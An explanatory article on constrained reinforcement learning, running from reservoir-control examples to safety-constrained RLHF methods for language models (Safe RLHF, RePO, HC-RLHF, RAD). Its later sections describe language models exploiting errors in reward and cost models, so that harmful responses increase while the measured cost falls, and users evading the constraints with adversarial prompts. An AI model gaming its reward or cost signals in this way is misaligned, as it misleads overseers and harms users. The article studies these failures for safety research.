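The drought example shows why mixing helps. Suppose there is a task for every success rate from 90% to 100%. The safe policy always tries to supply the households, so it serves them on at least 90% of days. The best policy for a normal year diverts on 30% of days and would serve them on only 63% of days in the worst drought. If the controller uses the normal-year policy in 74% of episodes and the safe policy in the rest, it meets the 70% floor on average in every task. This mixture diverts on 22.2% of days, the same as the robust policy.

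After 100 attempts to supply without a failure, we can be 99% confident that the success rate is at least 95.5%. The controller can then change the mixture to use the normal-year policy in 89% of episodes, which raises its return from 1.22 to 1.27 a day. After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the return is almost 1.30, which recovers nearly all of what the robust policy gives up.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on the new task, the agent needs on the order of $\mathcal{C}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $\mathcal{C}$ measures how varied the tasks are. This number does not depend on the number of states and actions. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. In a grid world, their method explored safely and learned faster than standard constrained algorithms and an earlier constrained meta-learning method.

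These results depend on two assumptions about the tasks. The new task must come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and one policy must be safe on all of them with the same minimum margin. The second assumption is reasonable for the reservoir, where always trying to supply is safe in any drought with a success rate above 70%. It is much more demanding in diabetes care, where a dose that one patient needs could be dangerous for another. (A controller that keeps updating its multiplier after deployment doesn't need a universally safe policy, but it meets the limit only in the long run.)

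### Which shifts remain

The methods cover different shifts, and each has its own condition:

| Method | Shift it is meant for | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust training | Any dynamics in a chosen set | The set contains the new dynamics |
| Adaptive shielding | A change in a hidden quantity such as friction | The pretrained networks can represent the new dynamics |
| Robust shielding | Errors from estimating the dynamics with limited data | The dynamics haven't changed since the designer collected the data |
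| SAFTER | New arrangements of obstacles | The robot still stops as the model predicts |
| Constrained meta-reinforcement learning | A new task like those in training | One known policy is safe on every task |

A designer can combine several of these methods. For example, a robust policy could be the safe starting point for adaptation, while a shield checks individual actions. But if the success rate in the reservoir falls to 60%, none of these methods can keep the floor, because no policy can.

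None of them corrects a faulty cost signal either, and adaptation can make the damage worse. Suppose a leak keeps water from the households on 10% of the days when the controller tries to supply them, but the sensor at the pumping station records every attempt as a success. The robust controller doesn't use the sensor after training, so it still serves the households on 70% of days. The adaptive controller responds to the readings as it would in a normal year and gradually diverts more water, until it serves the households on only 63% of days while the sensor records 70%.

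## How are these methods used to train language models, and do the constraints hold there?

When a language model is trained with constraints, the cost usually comes from a second neural network that predicts whether people would consider a response harmful. If those predictions are wrong, the measured cost can stay within the limit while the model still produces harmful responses.

To write the task as a CMDP, treat the prompt $x$ as the state, the whole response $y$ as the action and the language model as the policy. Each episode ends after one response. The problem is then

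$$\max_\pi\; E\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad E\bigl[C(x,y)\bigr] \le d,$$

where $R$ scores helpfulness and $C$ scores harm. The KL term keeps the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from before this stage of training. Both averages are over prompts and over the responses the model might give to each one. (In practice, the algorithm treats each token, a word or part of a word, as a separate action, and the reward and cost arrive with the last one.)

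Without the constraint, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit a language model to human preferences. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score each response. The probability that people prefer the first response is modelled as $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the scores of the first and second responses. If the first response scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability is 88%.

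### Separate judgements of help and harm

A detailed answer to a request for help with a crime is both helpful and harmful, so a single preference between it and a refusal is ambiguous. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

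The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and from the safety labels, which fix the zero point of the cost scale. The cost model's training objective treats $1/(1+e^{-C})$ as the probability that a response with cost $C$ is harmful, so a cost of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, a cost of 3 about 95%, and a cost of −3 about 5%.

Ideally, Dai and colleagues write, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so they limit the average instead. They use PPO-Lagrangian with a multiplier update on a logarithmic scale:

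$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(J_C - d).$$

The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, but it also slows the recovery of a low multiplier. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and an average cost 5 above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 to 1.22, but a multiplier of 0.1 only to 0.102. Returning from 0.1 to 1 would take about 46 updates, compared with five for the ordinary update with the same step size. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that also process images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjusted multiplier with a fixed penalty.

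Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, with a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the others. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. On the usual Elo scale, human ratings of the two models correspond to people choosing the final model over Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

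The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100 and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The smallest and largest penalties improved one quality at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 were more balanced but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

The drop to 2.45% is strong evidence that the whole procedure works, since people judged the responses. It is weaker evidence for the constraint alone, because the data also improved between rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model, added the prompts that had exposed weaknesses to the data, and collected new judgements.

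### Keeping a reward score in its useful range

A constraint can also protect against errors in the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimising the second model's score too far can reduce the gold-standard score, because the policy starts to exploit the second model's errors.

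In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) try to stop raising a reward score at the point where further increases make the text worse, which they call the proxy point. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human ratings. As either score rose, this average first improved and then got worse. The best combination of the two scores differed from the peaks found for each score separately, because the scores are correlated.

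The proxy points then become the constraint levels. The researchers compared three versions:

| Objective | Constraint on each score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay close to the original model | At least the proxy point | Good evaluation, but the intent score went past its proxy point |
| Stay close to the original model | Equal to the proxy point | Best evaluation at the end of training |
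| Maximise the combined scores | At most the proxy point | Worse than the other two, probably because training was unstable |

A floor on a score still lets the score rise beyond the range where it is reliable. The equality constraint prevents this because its multiplier can become negative and penalise further increases. It also remained more stable than ordinary PPO when training lasted three times as long. Setting the constraint levels 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

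The method depends on finding the proxy points, which took ten training runs and access to the evaluation measure. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a version that searches for them during a single longer run. The experiments used one small model and two scores, and no people judged the results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a reward model based on a large language model and used it as a baseline for its own approach.

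### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with Safe RLHF's constraint on average cost, which it calls safety compensation. In the paper's example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second response is almost certainly harmful.

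With a cost of 0 or 1, as in the reservoir, the average cost is the share of bad outcomes. Here, a very safe response can have a large negative cost, which offsets the positive costs of harmful ones. If safe responses have a cost of −10 and harmful ones +5, a limit of 0 on the average allows up to two thirds of responses to be harmful. Lowering the limit to −3 still allows up to 47%.

A designer could avoid this problem by converting each cost into a probability before averaging. The two responses in the example would then have an average probability of harm of about 50%, far above any sensible limit. But all the harmful responses could still be answers to one kind of prompt, just as district B bore the entire water shortage.

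Peng and colleagues also show the effect in training. They began with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint didn't make it safer, because the model met that constraint from the start.

### Penalising each violation

Their method, RePO, replaces $C$ in the penalty with $\max(0, C)$, so safe responses can't offset harmful ones. For responses with a cost of 0 or less, the algorithm only increases reward. For the others, it also reduces cost, with a weight $\lambda$ that grows after every batch that contains a violation:

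$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\bigl(\lambda + \alpha\,E[\max(0, C)],\; \lambda_{\max}\bigr).$$

For two responses with costs of −10 and +5, Safe RLHF would lower its multiplier because the average cost is −2.5, while RePO would raise its weight because the average violation is +2.5.

Peng and colleagues prove that, with no cap on $\lambda$, this is equivalent to requiring a cost of at most 0 for every response. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary can't meet that requirement exactly, because it gives every possible text a nonzero probability. In practice, RePO reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them.

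The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on the preference comparisons instead of using reinforcement learning. Helpfulness is the change in the reward model's average score.

| | Helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
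| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's Alpaca model had an average cost 12.5 below the limit, but 9% of its responses still exceeded the limit. RePO reduced this share to 4% without losing helpfulness. However, RePO's average cost was also lower than Safe RLHF's, especially with Llama, so some of its advantage may come from putting more weight on cost overall. Comparing it with Safe RLHF at a stricter limit would help show how much.

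### Testing the model before accepting it

An average over a sample of responses may also be below the limit by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two steps. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains the model with a margin that grows with the spread of the costs. It then tests the model on $m$ prompts that it kept out of training, and accepts the model only if

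$$\bar C + t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m} \le 0.$$

Here $\bar C$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs, and $t$ depends on the accepted chance of error. If the model fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the earlier model. If the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, the probability of accepting a model whose true average cost is above 0 is at most the accepted chance of error.

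This guarantee doesn't prevent safety compensation. If a model's responses have a cost of −10 in 60% of cases and +5 in the other 40%, then with 4,000 test prompts and a 10% chance of error, the upper bound on its average cost is about −3.85. The model passes easily although 40% of its responses are harmful.

In 30 trials with a 10% chance of error, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost was above the limit. The true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence), which is just within the target. But every candidate passed the test, so these trials don't show how well it rejects unsafe models. In single runs at five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. (As printed, the test compares the bound with 0 even when the limit is lower, so the proof covers only a limit of 0.)

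On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

### Constraining the whole distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's costs with those of a reference model at every point in the distribution. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of responses doesn't exceed. The new model is safer in the sense they want if $Q_{\text{new}}(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Their method, RAD, trains with a substitute for it:

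$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\bigr)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The designer chooses the required improvement $\kappa$ and the weights $w$. With equal weights, a model can satisfy the constraint even if its worst responses become worse, because the integral counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. For example, if the reference model's responses have a cost of 0 in 90% of cases and 5 in the rest, while the new model's have costs of −10 and 50, the integral is 9. That would satisfy a $\kappa$ of 5, although the cost of the worst tenth has risen from 5 to 50. If all the weight is on the worst tenth, the integral is 0 and the new model fails the constraint. The paper acknowledges that the substitute doesn't by itself establish dominance.

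The researchers report that RAD's responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, with competitive helpfulness. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach, risk-averse RLHF, which maximises the average reward of the worst share of responses but sets no limit on harm.

Two other papers keep the average constraint, or the trade-off behind it, but change the algorithm. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets a minimum for each secondary preference score and uses a primal-dual method designed to make the final model converge, not just the average over training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response.

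### When the cost model is wrong

In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe. If a model gives harmful responses 20% of the time and the cost model recognises 86% of those, 2.8% of all responses are harmful but classified as safe. The constraint doesn't discourage these responses, and if they are also helpful, the reward encourages more of them, so their number can grow while the measured cost falls.

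A multiplier partly reduces this problem. Once the average cost is within the limit, the multiplier falls and the algorithm pushes the cost score down less strongly, whereas a fixed penalty keeps pushing just as hard. But Safe RLHF has no similar ceiling on the reward score, so only the KL term discourages the model from exploiting errors in that score.

The last two columns of the RePO table show how much the choice of evaluation matters. The cost model rated 91% of the Safe RLHF Alpaca model's responses as safe, while GPT-4 rated only 51% as safe. The gap was 20 percentage points before training and 39 points after Safe RLHF. This increase is consistent with training having exploited the cost model's errors, but the two evaluations used mostly different prompts, which could also explain it. The cost model's ratings are also less independent than GPT-4's, because training used the same kind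 of cost model. *BeaverTails* (2023), the source of Safe RLHF's labelling scheme, likewise uses a cost model to show that training reduced harm on adversarial prompts.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between responses, without the separate safety labels. Adding the same constant to every cost wouldn't change any comparison, so a cost of 0 need not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The statistical test can therefore be correct about the average cost even if a response with a cost of 0 is already harmful.

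The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the final system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and other safety tests instead of relying on a high reward-model score. The same advice applies to a low score from the cost model.

### Unfamiliar and adversarial prompts

The average cost also depends on which prompts people send. Suppose 5% of training prompts lead to a harmful response with a cost of 5, and the rest lead to a safe one with a cost of −10. The average cost is then −9.25, which satisfies a limit of 0. But someone who wants harmful responses can send only prompts of the first kind, and that user's average cost is 5. Adding harmless prompts to the training set would lower the training average without making any response safer.

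After the first round of constrained training in Safe RLHF, researchers still found prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Adding these prompts to later rounds helped, but only with attacks that someone had already found. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues acknowledge that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment. They also acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

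RAD's developers report that it did better than Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests outside its training data. RePO also kept its lead in the GPT-4 evaluation, which drew mostly on prompts from other datasets. But GPT-4 classified 28% of the RePO Alpaca model's responses as unsafe, while the cost model put only 4% over the limit on the original test prompts.

### Constraints in deployed models

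It is harder to establish whether developers use such constraints in their products. Dai and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that describe using adversarial safety prompts in RLHF. These prompts are part of the training data, and their use doesn't show whether either company trained with such a constraint.

Second-hand accounts of how Meta trained its Llama 2 models differ. Dai and colleagues describe the training as combining scores using manually adjusted weights. The HC-RLHF paper describes it in one place as a heuristic combination of two reward models and in another as using the safety model as a constraint. Neither account shows that Meta solved a CMDP. The Safe RLHF, RePO and HC-RLHF experiments used open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so they can't show what developers do with their largest commercial models.
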